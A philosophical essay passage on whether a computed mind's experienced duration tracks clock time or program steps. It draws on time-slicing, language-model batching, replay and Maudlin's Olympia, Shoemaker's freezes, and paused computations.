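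On the step view, this makes no difference to how long the experience lasts. The clock view is harder to apply. Between exchanges, the left machine works for 10 milliseconds and the right machine for 30. A defender who measures experience by the time the hardware is at work could answer 10, 30 or even 40 milliseconds, by counting the left half, the right half or both added together. Measuring from one exchange to the next gives 30, but includes the time the left half spends waiting. It might be simplest to say that the mind is running whenever any part of it is, which also gives 30.

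The step view also faces a difficulty here, because its defenders must hold that the flash and the bang belong to a single experience, although one may end hours before the other begins. They can point out that the subject's later states represent the two as simultaneous, but this only concerns what the subject later judges. Someone who believes that the parts of an experience must exist at the same physical time will say that the judgment is mistaken.

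Neither half can get more than ten steps ahead, however long the gap on the clock, because it then needs a signal from the other. Halves that exchanged signals only every ten simulated minutes could drift ten simulated minutes apart. But we might doubt that even the two halves of an ordinary brain would share one experience if they exchanged nothing for ten minutes. How far parts of a mind can drift apart in simulated time therefore depends on how often they exchange signals, and the parts of a mind that is unified from one moment to the next can drift only slightly.

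### Language models and the counting of minds

The commercial systems behind chatbots already share processors in this way. A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. According to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, a processor is likely to work on many customers' requests at nearly the same time while producing a single reply. Its article compares the system to an agency of identical writers. A different writer may take over your script for each new line, and may write ten words of other people's scripts for every word of yours. Shanahan (2025) notes in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* that an operator can suspend the computation after any token, and in principle even partway through one, and use the hardware for something else without changing the output. He contrasts this with a brain, which has to keep pace with the world.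 For example, if a cook's brain paused, the pan would boil over.

The conversations are also causally separate. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes each one as insulated from the others, even when the same person is having several at once. In Lamport's terms, the events in one ongoing conversation are concurrent with those in another.

Yet language models differ from the ten simulated minds in ways that affect two of the candidate answers. A token doesn't stand for any interval of simulated time, so nothing corresponds to the 60 minutes unless someone supplies another unit. The share of processor time is also unclear, because operators usually run conversations in batches. The hardware fetches a portion of the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from memory once and applies it to every conversation in the batch. If a batch of ten conversations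 advances by one token in 20 milliseconds, it is unclear whether the processor spent 20 milliseconds on each conversation or 2. Much of that time may go on fetching weights that all ten conversations need. There may be no period that belongs to a single conversation, as the 3 minutes belonged to one mind under ordinary time-slicing.

We can ask how long a conversation lasts for its subject only if each conversation has a subject. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, asks what happens when a cluster of graphics processors interweaves computations that would each give rise to consciousness if run alone. Drawing on debates about personal identity, he sets out two options. Either many minds can exist interwoven in the same cluster, or the cluster can contain at most one. He considers both options coherent and doesn't see how to decide between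 them. If the same choice arises for our ten minds, it makes a large difference to the table, since we assumed in the right-hand column that there are ten subjects whose experiences we can add up.

The choice may depend on where a functionalist starts. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe two approaches taken from Shiller. A systems-first functionalist picks out a physical system and then asks whether it has the right functional organization. This works badly for chatbots, because one machine handles many conversations and one conversation can pass through many machines. A patterns-first functionalist looks for the right pattern of activity and accepts whatever hardware carries it out. This leads naturally to one candidate mind per conversation, and so to ten on our shared processor. The step view fits this approach well, because the dependencies that survive rescheduling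 are the kind of pattern a patterns-first functionalist looks for.

One reason to hesitate over patterns-first functionalism is that the hardware does little to keep the patterns apart. In *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, Shiller (2023) compares a brain to an army and a computer to a corporation. A satellite photograph shows roughly what an army is doing, as a brain scan shows roughly what a brain is doing, but to learn the state of a corporation you have to read its paperwork. Computer memory is a uniform array of bits, and nothing in it marks where one data structure ends and another begins. On our shared machine, an engineer could tell which bits belonged to which mind only by tracing how the programs used them. Shiller suggests that a system may need parts with more independent unity than this before it really has the functional organization that consciousness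 requires.

Shiller (2026) later named one form of this unity in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*. He calls a system "enbrained" to the degree that particular pieces of hardware carry out the main parts of its algorithm, keep the same roles from moment to moment, and work for that system alone. Human brains are fairly enbrained, but ordinary computers are not, even when they run only one program, because the same circuits do one job after another. To show why sharing might matter, he imagines running a single large algorithm on the idle neural circuits of sleeping volunteers, much as the SETI@home project processed data on idle home computers. It is hard to say whether this would create one mind spread across the sleepers, give each sleeper some experience of the work, or do neither.

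Shiller claims only that enbrainment might matter to some forms of functionalism and some theories of personal identity, not that consciousness requires it. If consciousness did require it, the ten time-sliced minds would have no experience, while a chip with a separate circuit for each neuron of one mind could still be conscious. This requirement would limit the step view to comparisons between enbrained machines, but it wouldn't show that speed matters, because such a chip could be fast or slow.

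The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that the steps of a chatbot's conversation have too little psychological connection for one subject to last through them, since little is carried over except the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this overlooks the internal results the model computes at each token, which later tokens draw on directly. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links to the 100 tokens before it. These links carry much more information than the text, and the implementation does not change the order in which the operations depend on one another.

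Beckmann and Butlin therefore consider the running of one model on one conversation a better candidate for the mind than the hardware, though they also take seriously two candidates based on the personas a model adopts. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers likewise ties the entity we talk with to the thread of the conversation rather than to any piece of hardware, so the same entity can continue when a different machine takes over. If Birch is right instead that at most a single pass through the model could have a subject, nobody experiences a whole conversation, and the time from its first token to its last is not the length of anyone's experience.

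## Steps computed out of order, repeated or merely replayed

A scheduler can interleave minds in many ways, but it always keeps the steps that depend on one another in order. If an experience depends only on a set of states and their sequence, it may not require the steps to be computed in that order, or at all. Would the experience still occur if a machine computed the end of the simulated hour before the beginning, or copied all the states from a file without computing anything?

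### Why step 7 waits for step 6

Scrambling a run is hard in practice because s(k + 1) = F(s(k), x(k)), so a machine can't compute state 7 until it has state 6. To produce the states in the order 7, 3, 9, an engineer would normally have to compute them all in the usual order, save them, and load them back into memory in the new order. The second pass only replays the saved states, and any experience may have occurred entirely during the first.

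In Egan's (1994) science fiction novel *Permutation City*, Paul Durham experiments on a conscious software copy of himself. In one experiment, the computer jumps ten seconds ahead and then computes the states in between in reverse order. The essay *Dust* objects that nobody could calculate the final state, complete with memories of those ten seconds, without first calculating the states that gave rise to the memories. In *The Dust Theory*, his later answers to readers' questions, Egan agrees that the jump would almost certainly be impossible. He suggests that the computer could work through the ten seconds in some obscure encoding and then find the final state in the standard one. But the computer would then have already done the ordinary computation in the obscure encoding.

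A reader pointed out to Egan that an algorithm called Hashlife can sometimes skip huge numbers of steps in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. It does this by storing the outcomes of patterns it has already worked out. Egan doubts it would help simulate a human body, because configurations that perform complex computations rarely repeat in a useful way.

### Starting on the future before the past is finished

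Mathematicians do have a way to begin later steps early. In 2001, Jacques-Louis Lions, Yvon Maday and Gabriel Turinici published the parareal method, which divides a stretch of simulated time among several processors. Suppose we split one simulated second into ten intervals of 100 milliseconds:

1. A cheap, coarse version of the model runs through the whole second and guesses the state at the start of each interval.
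2. Ten processors run the full model on all ten intervals at once, starting from those guesses.
3. The program uses the results to correct the starting states.
4. The processors repeat steps 2 and 3 until the corrections are too small to matter.

Write u(n, r) for the starting state of interval n in round r, and Fine(u) and Coarse(u) for the states that the full and coarse models reach after an interval that starts from u. The correction is

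u(n + 1, r + 1) = Coarse(u(n, r + 1)) + Fine(u(n, r)) − Coarse(u(n, r)).

The last two terms give the coarse model's error from the previous round, which the program adds to the new coarse guess. Interval 1 starts from the true state, so its result is exact after one round. Interval 2 is exact after two rounds, and so on. Ten rounds would reproduce the ordinary run exactly but save no time. If three rounds are accurate enough, the processors run 10 + 9 + 8 = 27 intervals, or 2,700 steps, to produce a simulated second of 1,000 steps. The method works poorly for chaotic systems, where small errors grow quickly, so it might not suit a brain.

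If the model is conscious, it is unclear which of the 2,700 steps it experienced. Counting them all gives 2.7 seconds of experience, most of it in slightly different drafts of the same moments. Counting only the final version of each interval gives one second, but those versions don't lead into one another in the usual way. Under the formula, the final version of interval 10 gets its starting state partly from the second draft of interval 9. The third and final version of interval 9 is computed at the same time as the final version of interval 10, and its end state nearly matches that starting state only because the corrections have become tiny. Read in order, the accepted states look like one continuous second, but some of their causes are in drafts the program discarded.

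Other programs guess and then discard much longer stretches. In Time Warp, a method the computer scientist David Jefferson described in 1985, parts of a simulation run ahead without waiting for messages from each other. If a message arrives that a part should already have taken into account, that part returns to a saved state and tries again, which is called rollback. If our simulated mind is on the phone to a friend in the ordinary world, the computer might assume that the friend will stay silent for the next simulated second and compute 1,000 steps of waiting. If a message then shows that the friend spoke after 400 steps, the computer deletes the last 600 and recomputes them with the friend's voice.

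The mind will never remember the 600 milliseconds of silence, but people can feel things they later forget. The computer produced each deleted state from the one before it, just as it did the states it kept. Salom argues that, if classical physics can explain experience, what happens to a system later can't affect what it experienced earlier. Smashing a brain with a hammer doesn't change how the previous five minutes felt. By the same reasoning, deleting the states can't undo the experience of silence, and a defender of the step view should probably accept that the mind lived through both versions.

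In Egan's novel, a neurosurgeon makes the first conscious copy of a human, which begs him to let it out. He shuts it down but repeats the demonstration several times, reasoning that an exact repetition can't cause additional distress. On Salom's view, the same process starting from the same state must produce the same experience every time. The surgeon's reasoning is consistent with that view, but it holds only if a second identical episode of distress adds nothing to the first.

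### Copying the marks in the sand

Salom also considers replay, using his wind-driven machine that marks Xs and Os in sand. He changes it to write each new state on a fresh row and erase nothing, so after an hour of simulated time the sand contains a complete log of the run. A second machine then reproduces the rows further down the beach, copying each one from the log without calculating it. Salom imagines a series of hybrid machines between the calculating one and the copying one, and finds nothing in the series that could make the experience disappear. He concludes that copying must produce experience just as well as calculating does.

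Salom accepts that copying and calculating are different in mathematics, but argues that in classical physics there are only movements of wood and sand. The two runs do differ physically, though. Row 7 comes from row 6 in the calculated run, but in the copied run it comes from the old row 7 far up the beach, and would look the same if somebody had smudged the new row 6. Someone who thinks this difference matters can reject Salom's conclusion, but must then say where in the series of hybrids the experience ends.

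### Scattering a brain and its states

In Zuboff's 1981 short story *The Story of a Brain*, the connections within a brain disappear one at a time. Scientists keep a dying man's brain in a bath and make it fire in the patterns of pleasant experiences. When a drunken watchman accidentally splits it in two, they consider joining the halves with wires, but signals would take too long to cross. Instead, they fit each half with a device that delivers the impulses the other half would have sent. Since neither half now affects the other, the scientists see no need to run them together, and two laboratories can play the two halves of an experience on different days. A worried colleague, Cassander, keeps asking whether they have removed something essential. The others ask in reply how either half could register the change.

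Ten centuries later, billions of people each look after a single neuron in its own bath. They still fire the neurons in the right order, but nobody has a reason to insist on it. One of them realises that if location, causal connection and timing don't matter, then one neuron of each type, firing once, would be enough for every possible experience. The neurons in any bystander's head would already provide those firings. But then nobody's experiences would be good evidence that brains exist, and the scientists would have undermined the physiology on which they based the project.

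*Permutation City* makes a similar point with a computer. In Durham's first experiment, his copy counts to ten while the computer produces complete descriptions of its brain less and less often, from once a millisecond to once every ten seconds. In the last trial, the copy still counts steadily and still feels a cut on its forearm sting, although no complete description exists between the start and the end. A control copy run at the normal resolution ends up in the same state. The computer still has to generate vast numbers of partial results during the ten seconds, so the experiment removes most of the complete states but leaves the chain of causes in place.

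The scrambled runs are also supposed to remove the chain. If the copy's experience survives any rearrangement of its states in time and space, the computer seems only to make the states exist somewhere. Unrelated events scattered across the universe would also match those states under some interpretation. Durham's "dust theory" is that these events, the dust, are enough for the experience, and that every possible mind therefore exists without anyone running it.

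Egan does not take the theory very seriously, although he knows of no convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. He thinks that insisting on causal connections between the states doesn't help, because the theory holds that causality is nothing more than correlations between states. He objects instead that the world is too orderly. If every arrangement of dust that contained an observer were real, observers surrounded by chaos would outnumber those in a world with uniform laws by billions to one. The order we observe is therefore good evidence against the theory, if we can treat ourselves as fairly typical observers. He adds that Durham's experiments prove nothing, since the copy's final state, including its report, is determined in advance.

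Egan thinks Moravec (1998) seriously proposes essentially the same ideas in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*. Moravec, a roboticist, holds in *Existence as Ascription* that an interpretation links the machine to the mind inside it. We can read the same storage locations as bits, temperatures or feelings. On the Platonic view he describes, a soul consists of abstract relationships, and a simulation only lets us observe them. This seems to imply that mistreating a person is no worse than choosing a cruel action in a video game. Moravec replies that choices still have consequences for the person who makes them.

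If the relationships exist whether or not anyone computes them, a machine's speed makes no difference, as the step view holds. But it would also make no difference whether the machine was switched on, which is more than a defender of the step view wants to show.

The universal dovetailer, devised by the computer scientist and logician Bruno Marchal, runs every program without scattering its states. It runs the first program for a step, then the first two for a step each, then the first three, and so on forever. It will eventually reach any given step of any program, even though some programs never halt. If our novel reader were the first program on the list, the dovetailer would take k steps to move the reader from step k to step k + 1. At a microsecond per step, the simulated hour would take about 75 days, and by the end the reader would advance only once every 3.6 seconds. If the program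 kept running, the reader's mind would slow down without limit. But the dovetailer is only time-slicing among an ever longer list of programs, and it still computes each of a program's states from the one before.

### Can a rock read a novel?

Dust theory is closely related to an objection that Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised against computational accounts of the mind. Over the next few seconds, the atoms in a rock will pass through a series of physical states, p(0), p(1) and so on. We can make a table in which p(0) stands for s(0), p(1) for s(1), and so on to the end of the novel reader's hour. Under this table, the rock carries out the whole computation in those few seconds. Under other tables, it does so in a microsecond, or backwards. Putnam argued in 1988 that any ordinary object can implement any finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of states) in this way, and Searle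 suggested that the wall behind him was running a word processor. If they are right, saying that something runs a certain computation tells us almost nothing about it.

A natural reply is that the table describes only what happened once. In an example from Campero and colleagues, matching some event to 3 × 3 = 9 doesn't make an object a multiplier, because a multiplier must also give the right answers for other numbers. Chalmers similarly argues that a system implements a computation only if its states cause one another in the right pattern, including the transitions it would have made from other states and with other inputs. The rock's table doesn't show what would have happened if the reader had turned to a different page.

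In 1996, Chalmers showed that this condition was still too weak if we could define physical states however we liked, because a device with only a clock and a dial could meet it for any finite automaton without inputs. The dial setting stands for the starting state, and the clock shows how far the run has gone. He therefore also required the states to have separate parts, such as one for each neuron, with each part matched to a different piece of the physical system and the right causal influences between the pieces. A clock and a dial don't have enough parts that affect one another in the right ways. The added requirement also rules out an ordinary stone, though critics still argue about whether some ingenious choice of physical states could get round it.

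### The laziest conscious machine

The philosopher Colin Klein, in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, notes that one famous argument against computational theories does not rely on the rock. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, assumes that conditions about what would have happened are enough to rule out such cases, and then attacks those conditions. He begins with three claims that a computationalist would probably want to accept:

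- Running a particular program on a particular input is enough for a particular experience, such as a toothache.
- Nothing has that experience unless it performs a nontrivial computation.
- What a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity during that period, so an object that does nothing can't make a difference.

Maudlin then builds a machine that does as little as possible while still running the program:

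1. He starts with Klara, a clockwork computer that already runs it. Klara's memory is a row of water troughs, in which full and empty stand for 1 and 0.
2. He moves the troughs into the order in which Klara uses them during one run. If Klara goes back to a trough, he puts another at the later position and joins the two with a pipe, so that they share their contents.
3. He replaces Klara with an arm that travels along the row, filling and emptying the troughs exactly as Klara did. The arm ignores what is in them, so it isn't performing any interesting computation.
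4. To each trough he adds a float, which is connected by a chain to a spare copy of Klara. A block of wood holds the gears of each copy still, in the state that Klara had reached at that point in the run.

If a trough contains something unexpected, the float moves and pulls out the block. That copy of Klara takes over, and the arm stops. The whole machine, which Maudlin calls Olympia, therefore behaves as the program requires on every input. But on the original input no float moves, so every copy of Klara stays frozen and only the arm moves, travelling along the troughs.

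According to the first claim, Olympia has a toothache during this run. According to the second, the arm alone would not have one. But Olympia differs from the arm only in having frozen machinery attached, which makes no difference according to the third claim. To sharpen the contradiction, Maudlin slips a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy, so that the copy would jam if anyone removed the block. The metal touches nothing, but Olympia no longer runs the program, because it would now fail on other inputs. It is hard to see how the metal could end the toothache.

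A computationalist might give up the third claim and say that idle parts matter. Maudlin replies that somebody could then lose consciousness because someone cut a connection between two neurons that weren't going to fire anyway. Campero and colleagues report Klein's point that anaesthetics presumably work by stopping activity that would otherwise have happened, not by changing neurons that would have stayed silent. They add that silence can sometimes carry information, as a zero does in a computer's memory. But a silent neuron in a working network still affects what its neighbours do, unlike the frozen copies of Klara.

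Other replies reject the comparison between Olympia and Klara. In *Olympia and Other O-Machines*, Klein argues that a machine's architecture depends on where we could intervene in its basic operations. On this account, a machine that merely reproduces a pre-programmed series of changes belongs with Turing's "O-machines", which get some of their answers from an outside source called an oracle. Olympia still computes, but arguments about ordinary Turing machines need not apply to it. In *Conscious Computations*, Valerie Hardcastle says Maudlin overlooks the distinction between an algorithm and the actual computations. Both replies give defenders of the step view a reason to care how a machine gets from one state to the next, not only whether it would produce the right states.

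Maudlin draws a similar lesson. He compares Olympia to a film, in which a series of still frames gives an illusion of movement, and concludes that consciousness requires active causal connections as well as the right program. Marchal developed a related argument from the playback of a recorded computation, but he kept the computational theory and gave up the idea that experience depends on physical activity.

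### From order to production

Defenders of the step view who want physical activity to matter must require each state to produce the next through a process that actually operates and depends on the relevant details of the state. Salom's copied rows fail this test because each comes from an old log. Olympia's troughs fail it because their contents have no effect on the arm. Maudlin applies a similar test to Zuboff's scattered brain. In an ordinary brain, it may be true that neuron B would not have fired if neuron A had not. Once a programmed device makes B fire regardless, this is no longer true, and A no longer plays its role in B's firing.

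The parareal run passes within each 100-millisecond interval but may not pass where the intervals join. An experience that takes longer than 100 milliseconds to develop might therefore never occur in a single unbroken chain, even though the final record contains every state it needs.

The requirement that states produce one another has borderline cases. An ordinary program contains many instructions that it doesn't use on a given run, and deleting them doesn't change the activity on that run. An engineer could then delete the tests that decide which instructions to use, and eventually arrive at something like Olympia's arm. It isn't obvious at which deletion the states stop producing one another. This is a problem for anyone who wants a sharp line between computing and replaying, but a few clear cases of each may be enough for the step view.

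The argument that a mind wouldn't notice a change of speed raises a more awkward problem, because a mind wouldn't notice a replay either. Zuboff's scientists use the same argument at every stage. If the failure to notice shows that speed doesn't matter, it also seems to show that causes don't matter. The step view needs a reason to treat the two cases differently, and the best one is probably that a slow machine still follows the program's rule for computing each state from the one before, while a machine replaying a log only copies the states.

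Causation therefore constrains the order of the steps but not the time between them. State 7 must come after state 6, but the gap could be a microsecond or a millennium. Maudlin rejects computationalism but agrees that a computer could complete one cycle every 1,000 years without any change in its computational structure. He finds it very odd that such a machine might be conscious, but sees no way to turn that oddness into a rational objection.

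A defender of the clock view can accept that the steps must be causally produced and reply that causal production is a physical process that takes time. If the process matters, perhaps its duration matters too. The causal requirement distinguishes a slow run from a replay, but the step view still needs the premise that equal numbers of steps produce equal amounts of experienced time.

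## Whether a paused computation experiences the gap

Campero and colleagues quote two questions from Shiller about gaps in a computation. In the first case, an operator stops a computation while its subject is in the middle of an experience and restarts it 1,000 years later. Shiller asks whether the experience lasts for all those years or the subject feels nothing until the restart. In the second case, nobody pauses the machine, but its clock ticks only once in a thousand years, so it sits motionless between steps. Shiller asks whether its experiences would come and go with the ticks.

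We can't find out by asking the subject, because the pause doesn't affect its next state. If our novel reader stops after step 2,000,000, the next state is s(2,000,001) no matter when the machine computes it, and the reader carries on with the sentence. Shanahan notes that a chatbot conversation can likewise stop between turns as well as between tokens. A user who replies after a week gets the same answer as one who replies at once, provided the software doesn't include the date in the model's input.

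There are at least four ways for a mind's next step to come late:

- The whole world stops, including every clock.
- The mind's program waits in memory while the processor runs other programs, as in time-slicing.
- The operator saves the state to a disk and cuts the power.
- The machine runs without interruption but holds each state for longer before it moves to the next.

The reader goes through the same states in the same order in all four cases, so anyone who treats the cases differently has to base the distinction on the hardware or on time itself. Most people would probably treat them differently, saying that a mind saved on a disk feels nothing, while a mind whose states last longer is just slow.

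### A world that freezes every sixty years

Aristotle thought that time does not exist without change, so there could be no period in which the whole world stopped. His evidence was that we don't realise time has passed when our minds do not change, or when we fail to notice that they have. He mentioned a legend in which people who slept among the heroes in Sardinia woke and joined the earlier "now" to the later one, leaving out the interval. Much the same happens when a program is paused after state 2,000,000 and resumes at state 2,000,001.

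In *Time Without Change*, Shoemaker (1969) argues that people could have good reason to believe in an interval that nobody noticed. He imagines a world with three regions. Every so often, everything in one region stops for a year while people in the others look on. Afterwards, eggs laid just before the freeze are still fresh, and a glass of beer still has its foam. A man who stopped mid-sentence finishes it, and neither he nor his listeners notice an interruption. But if he was looking into another region when the freeze began, he seems to see saplings there turn into trees in an instant.

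The inhabitants keep records and find that region A freezes every third year, B every fourth and C every fifth. A and B therefore freeze together every twelfth year, A and C every fifteenth, and B and C every twentieth, and people in the remaining region can confirm each joint freeze. The same pattern implies that all three freeze together every sixtieth year. Nobody can observe this, but the inhabitants have reason to believe that a year then passes without any change.

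They could instead suppose that all three regions skip the freeze that is due in the sixtieth year. Shoemaker replies that this is a more complicated rule, and that further evidence could make it look contrived. Suppose that freezes vary in length, and that before each one people find it harder to move their limbs. If a longer period of sluggishness has always come before a longer freeze, sluggishness in all three regions at once would be evidence that a total freeze was about to begin. Benovsky (2012), in *The Causal Efficiency of the Passage of Time*, objects that this shows at most that the inhabitants would have reasons to believe in total freezes, not that such freezes are possible. He adds that light could neither enter nor leave a frozen region, so that it would seem to have vanished, not stopped. (Shoemaker had suggested imagining a world where vision works without light travelling.)

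Shoemaker argues that time could pass without change, but that nobody could be aware of a changeless interval while it was going on. If you watch a motionless object and keep track of the time, you know after two minutes that you have watched it for two, and a minute later that you have watched it for three. Your knowledge changes during the interval, so the interval isn't changeless.

But this argument concerns knowing that time is passing, and an experience might continue without that knowledge. In a footnote, Shoemaker considers someone whose memory goes back only a minute and who is aware, at every moment, that the object has stayed the same for the last minute. He is inclined to think that the supposed change in this person's mind is not a real one, but he does not settle the question. If it isn't real, a mind might be aware of something for a while without changing. The man frozen in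 mid-sentence could then have had one unchanging experience for a year and still finish his sentence as if nothing had happened. Shoemaker writes that people who had been frozen would come to believe they had been unconscious, but the fresh eggs and the foam are evidence only that nothing changed.

If an unchanging state is enough for experience, your experience of the last word you read might also have lasted a billion years without your knowing. Shoemaker discusses a similar worry about clock time, that billions of years might have passed without change since your last meal. He answers that our simplest theories of the world contain no such intervals, and that it could never be sensible to believe in intervals that nothing could reveal. This is a good reason not to believe in hidden freezes, but it does not help with a computer that stops while the rest of the world carries on, because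 anyone in the machine room can time the pause.

An ordinary pause is also easier to end, because a timer or an operator outside the program can restart the computer. In a total freeze, the last instant is exactly like the first, so if the state of the world at the last instant were enough to restart things, the freeze would have ended as soon as it began. Shoemaker concludes that the inhabitants would have to accept a kind of cause unknown in our world, in which something happens because everything has been still for a year. Benovsky accepts this and suggests that the mere passage of time can be a cause.

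### While the voltages change, or while they stay put

The dilemma for clocked machines is whether experience goes with the transitions between states or with the states themselves. Imagine a chip that advances the whole model by one step at each tick of its clock. After a tick, voltages change throughout the chip for 0.8 microseconds until they settle on the next state. Nothing else changes until the next tick. For the simulated hour of 3.6 million steps, the totals depend on how often the clock ticks:

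| Clock time per step | Total time with voltages changing | Total time with voltages still |
|---|---|---|
| 1 microsecond | 2.88 seconds | 0.72 seconds |
| 32 milliseconds | 2.88 seconds | about 32 hours |
| 1,000 years | 2.88 seconds | about 3.6 billion years |

If experience belongs to the transitions, the answer to Shiller's second question is yes, and the reader is conscious for less than a microsecond every thousand years. The machine that takes a microsecond over each step also has gaps in its experience, though shorter ones, because its voltages don't change for a fifth of the time. A pause of 1,000 years in the middle of the run adds nothing to any figure in the middle column. A defender of the clock view who accepts this will say that the experience lasted 2.88 seconds at all three speeds. They will agree with the step view that slowing this chip's clock makes no difference, but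 will still disagree with it about a chip with slower switches.

If experience belongs to the states, it continues while the voltages stay constant, and a pause prolongs it. On the clock view, the reader's impression of half a word could last 1,000 years. If a switched-off machine counts as holding the state, time spent switched off would also add weight to a desire, a result Bostrom considered absurd. On the step view, the impression still counts as a millisecond for the reader, but a defender would have to accept that the reader is having it throughout the 1,000 years.

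The obvious objection to transitions is that experience doesn't seem to flicker. Mogensen replies, in discussing whether human perception comes in separate frames, that an experience of something as continuous need not itself be continuous, just as an experience of a red patch is not itself red. He also points out that experience could change in jumps without having gaps, as a liquid crystal display holds each image until the next. He thinks the evidence for jumps in human perception does not show that there are gaps between them. Both halves of the dilemma are therefore compatible with how things seem to the subject.

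A more serious difficulty is that the description of the computation leaves out the voltages while they are changing. *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007), a preprint that discusses when a physical system implements a computation, notes that we usually match physical states to computational ones only at particular times, or within narrow ranges of time, one for each step. The paper allows a wider range if it is clear which computational state the system is in at each step. Under this rule, a state held for 1,000 years is still one state, while the half-changed voltages between two states may not match anything in the program. It would be odd for a computational functionalist to say that the computation determines the experience and then place the whole experience in the moments that the description of the computation leaves out.

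Transitions also leave much of the mind's state unchanged. When the reader looks steadily at a page, many of the stored values representing it stay the same from one step to the next. If only the changes are conscious, the page should disappear from view. Somebody who favours transitions can reply that producing the next state involves all of the previous one, including the values that don't change. This reply works for a program that recomputes every neuron at every step, but not for one that skips neurons whose values won't change.

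The main objection to the view that holding a state is enough for experience is that a disk in a drawer, or a printout, could hold the reader's state as accurately as the chip does. On that view, the disk is having the experience too. A defender could say that the state must be in the machine's working circuits, ready to produce the next one. A defender could also point out that in one common kind of memory circuit, two switches keep each other in position while the power is on, so the circuit actively maintains its state, whereas a magnetised spot on a disk just stays as it is. This would separate the slow machine from the disk. However, engineers can also build processors whose working memory keeps its contents without power. Such a processor could run the same program at the same speed as an ordinary one, and it is hard to believe that only the mind on the ordinary processor has experiences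 between ticks.

The same dilemma applies to the efficient program that computes a constant pain once and keeps it in memory. If experience belongs to transitions between states, the pain ends as soon as the program has computed it. If it belongs to the states themselves, the pain lasts as long as it stays in memory, even while the processor runs something else.

### From a fraction of a microsecond to a millennium

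Shiller's second question suggests a way to connect slow machines with paused ones. We can call it the argument from limits:

1. On the fast chip, the voltages are still for 0.2 microseconds in every step.
2. If the fast chip produces a normal stream of experience, these tiny pauses don't spoil it.
3. Making each pause slightly longer never turns a normal stream of experience into something else.
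4. Therefore a chip that pauses for 1,000 years in every step also produces a normal stream of experience.

A single long pause in an otherwise fast run is then not a problem either, since it lengthens only one of these intervals. Bostrom argued in the opposite direction, from long pauses to short ones.

The argument from limits implies that long and short pauses are alike, but it doesn't establish what happens during either. If experience belongs to transitions between states, the stream of experience is just as full of gaps on the fast chip as on a slow one, and this is less disturbing only because the gaps are shorter. If experience belongs to the states themselves, the subject has experiences throughout each pause, whether the pause lasts 0.2 microseconds or 1,000 years. Someone who accepts the argument can hold either view, but would find it difficult to apply one to a slow clock and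 the other to a long pause.

Premise 3 is also open to doubt, because many small changes can add up to one that matters. A film seems to move at 24 frames a second but not at one frame a minute, although there is no exact speed at which the movement stops. But that limit comes from the audience, whose eyes and brains work at their own pace. A slowed mind has no such audience, because everything in it that could register the frames has slowed down as well. Someone who thinks there is a maximum length of pause that experience can survive therefore needs a physical reason for it, such as a hardware process that has to finish within a certain time.

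Some early microprocessors stored bits as electric charge that leaked away, so they lost data if their clocks ran below a minimum speed. Slowing such a chip too far would disrupt the reader's experience, but only because it would change the reader's states, so this limit doesn't help answer the question. Later versions of some of these chips could stop completely and resume without an error.

A very long pause also differs from one that never ends. State 2,000,001 follows any finite pause, but if the operator never restarts the machine, that state never occurs and the experience has stopped in the middle of a word. We can't work out what happens in the endless case by gradually lengthening the pause, because there is no longest finite pause. If experience belongs to states, the abandoned machine goes on having the same half-formed impression until its memory fails.

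### An experience with no place inside a cycle

Both sides of the dilemma assume that experience happens in identifiable parts of each cycle. A third option is that experience belongs to a pattern of states and transitions that extends over many cycles, and has no location within any one of them. Two people playing chess by post may make a move a week. Their game needs both positions and moves, so it would be strange to ask whether it consists of the moments when they move the pieces or the days when the pieces stand still. If one player goes abroad for a year, the game spans that year even though nothing happens in it.

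This fits fairly well with what we know about brains. Nobody expects to find a complete human experience in a single nanosecond, and there may be no answer to whether you were conscious during a particular one. On the fast chip, half a second of the reader's simulated experience takes 500 cycles. If seeing a word takes about that many, there may also be no answer to what the reader feels in the last fifth of cycle 300.

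On the machine that ticks once in a thousand years, the same 500 cycles take half a million years. If we ask whether the reader is conscious throughout a Tuesday between two ticks, the question no longer seems too fine-grained to have an answer. Defenders of the third option can reply that the grain of experience gets coarser as the machine slows down, so that a Tuesday is to this reader what about three nanoseconds are to us. But that assumes that the reader's experience should be divided by the program's steps and not by the clock, which is what the step view and the clock view disagree about. The third option therefore removes the puzzle for fast chips without assuming either view, but has to assume the step view to remove it for very slow ones.

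Suppose the operator stops the machine after 250 of the 500 cycles. If seeing the word requires the whole pattern, whether the reader was in the middle of seeing it depends on whether somebody restarts the machine a thousand years later. Salom's principle that later events can't change an earlier experience seems to rule this out. A defender of this view could say that the first 250 cycles are enough for a briefer or vaguer experience, which the later ones extend. This answer seems reasonable, but the defender must also say how short a pattern can be and still be an experience. If a single cycle is enough, the original dilemma returns.

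Shanahan suggests that we might one day extend the language of consciousness to systems like language models but decide that the concept of experience having a temporal character doesn't apply to them. This would be another way to avoid locating the experience. It may be reasonable for a chatbot, whose tokens don't represent any amount of simulated time. It is harder to accept for the novel reader, because that reader complains that the afternoon is dragging.

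### Brains that have stopped

People sometimes lose consciousness for hours and wake with no sense of a gap. After general anaesthesia, patients often say that they were counting backwards and then it was over. But anaesthesia changes the brain's activity rather than pausing it. Under a typical anaesthetic, neurons keep firing, in slower and more uniform rhythms. Under a very deep one, the electrical activity recorded at the scalp may disappear for several seconds at a time and then return in bursts.

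Some heart operations come closer to pausing the brain. To repair the arch of the aorta, surgeons may cool a patient to below about 20°C, until electrodes on the scalp detect no brain activity, and then stop the circulation, often for around half an hour. Patients can recover with their memories and personalities intact. Solé (2007), in *Consciousness, brains and the replica problem*, mentions people who recovered without lasting complications after hours of severe hypothermia with no pulse or detectable brain activity. He argues that the earlier self does not return and a new one takes its place, but this doesn't imply that anybody had an experience while the brain was inactive.

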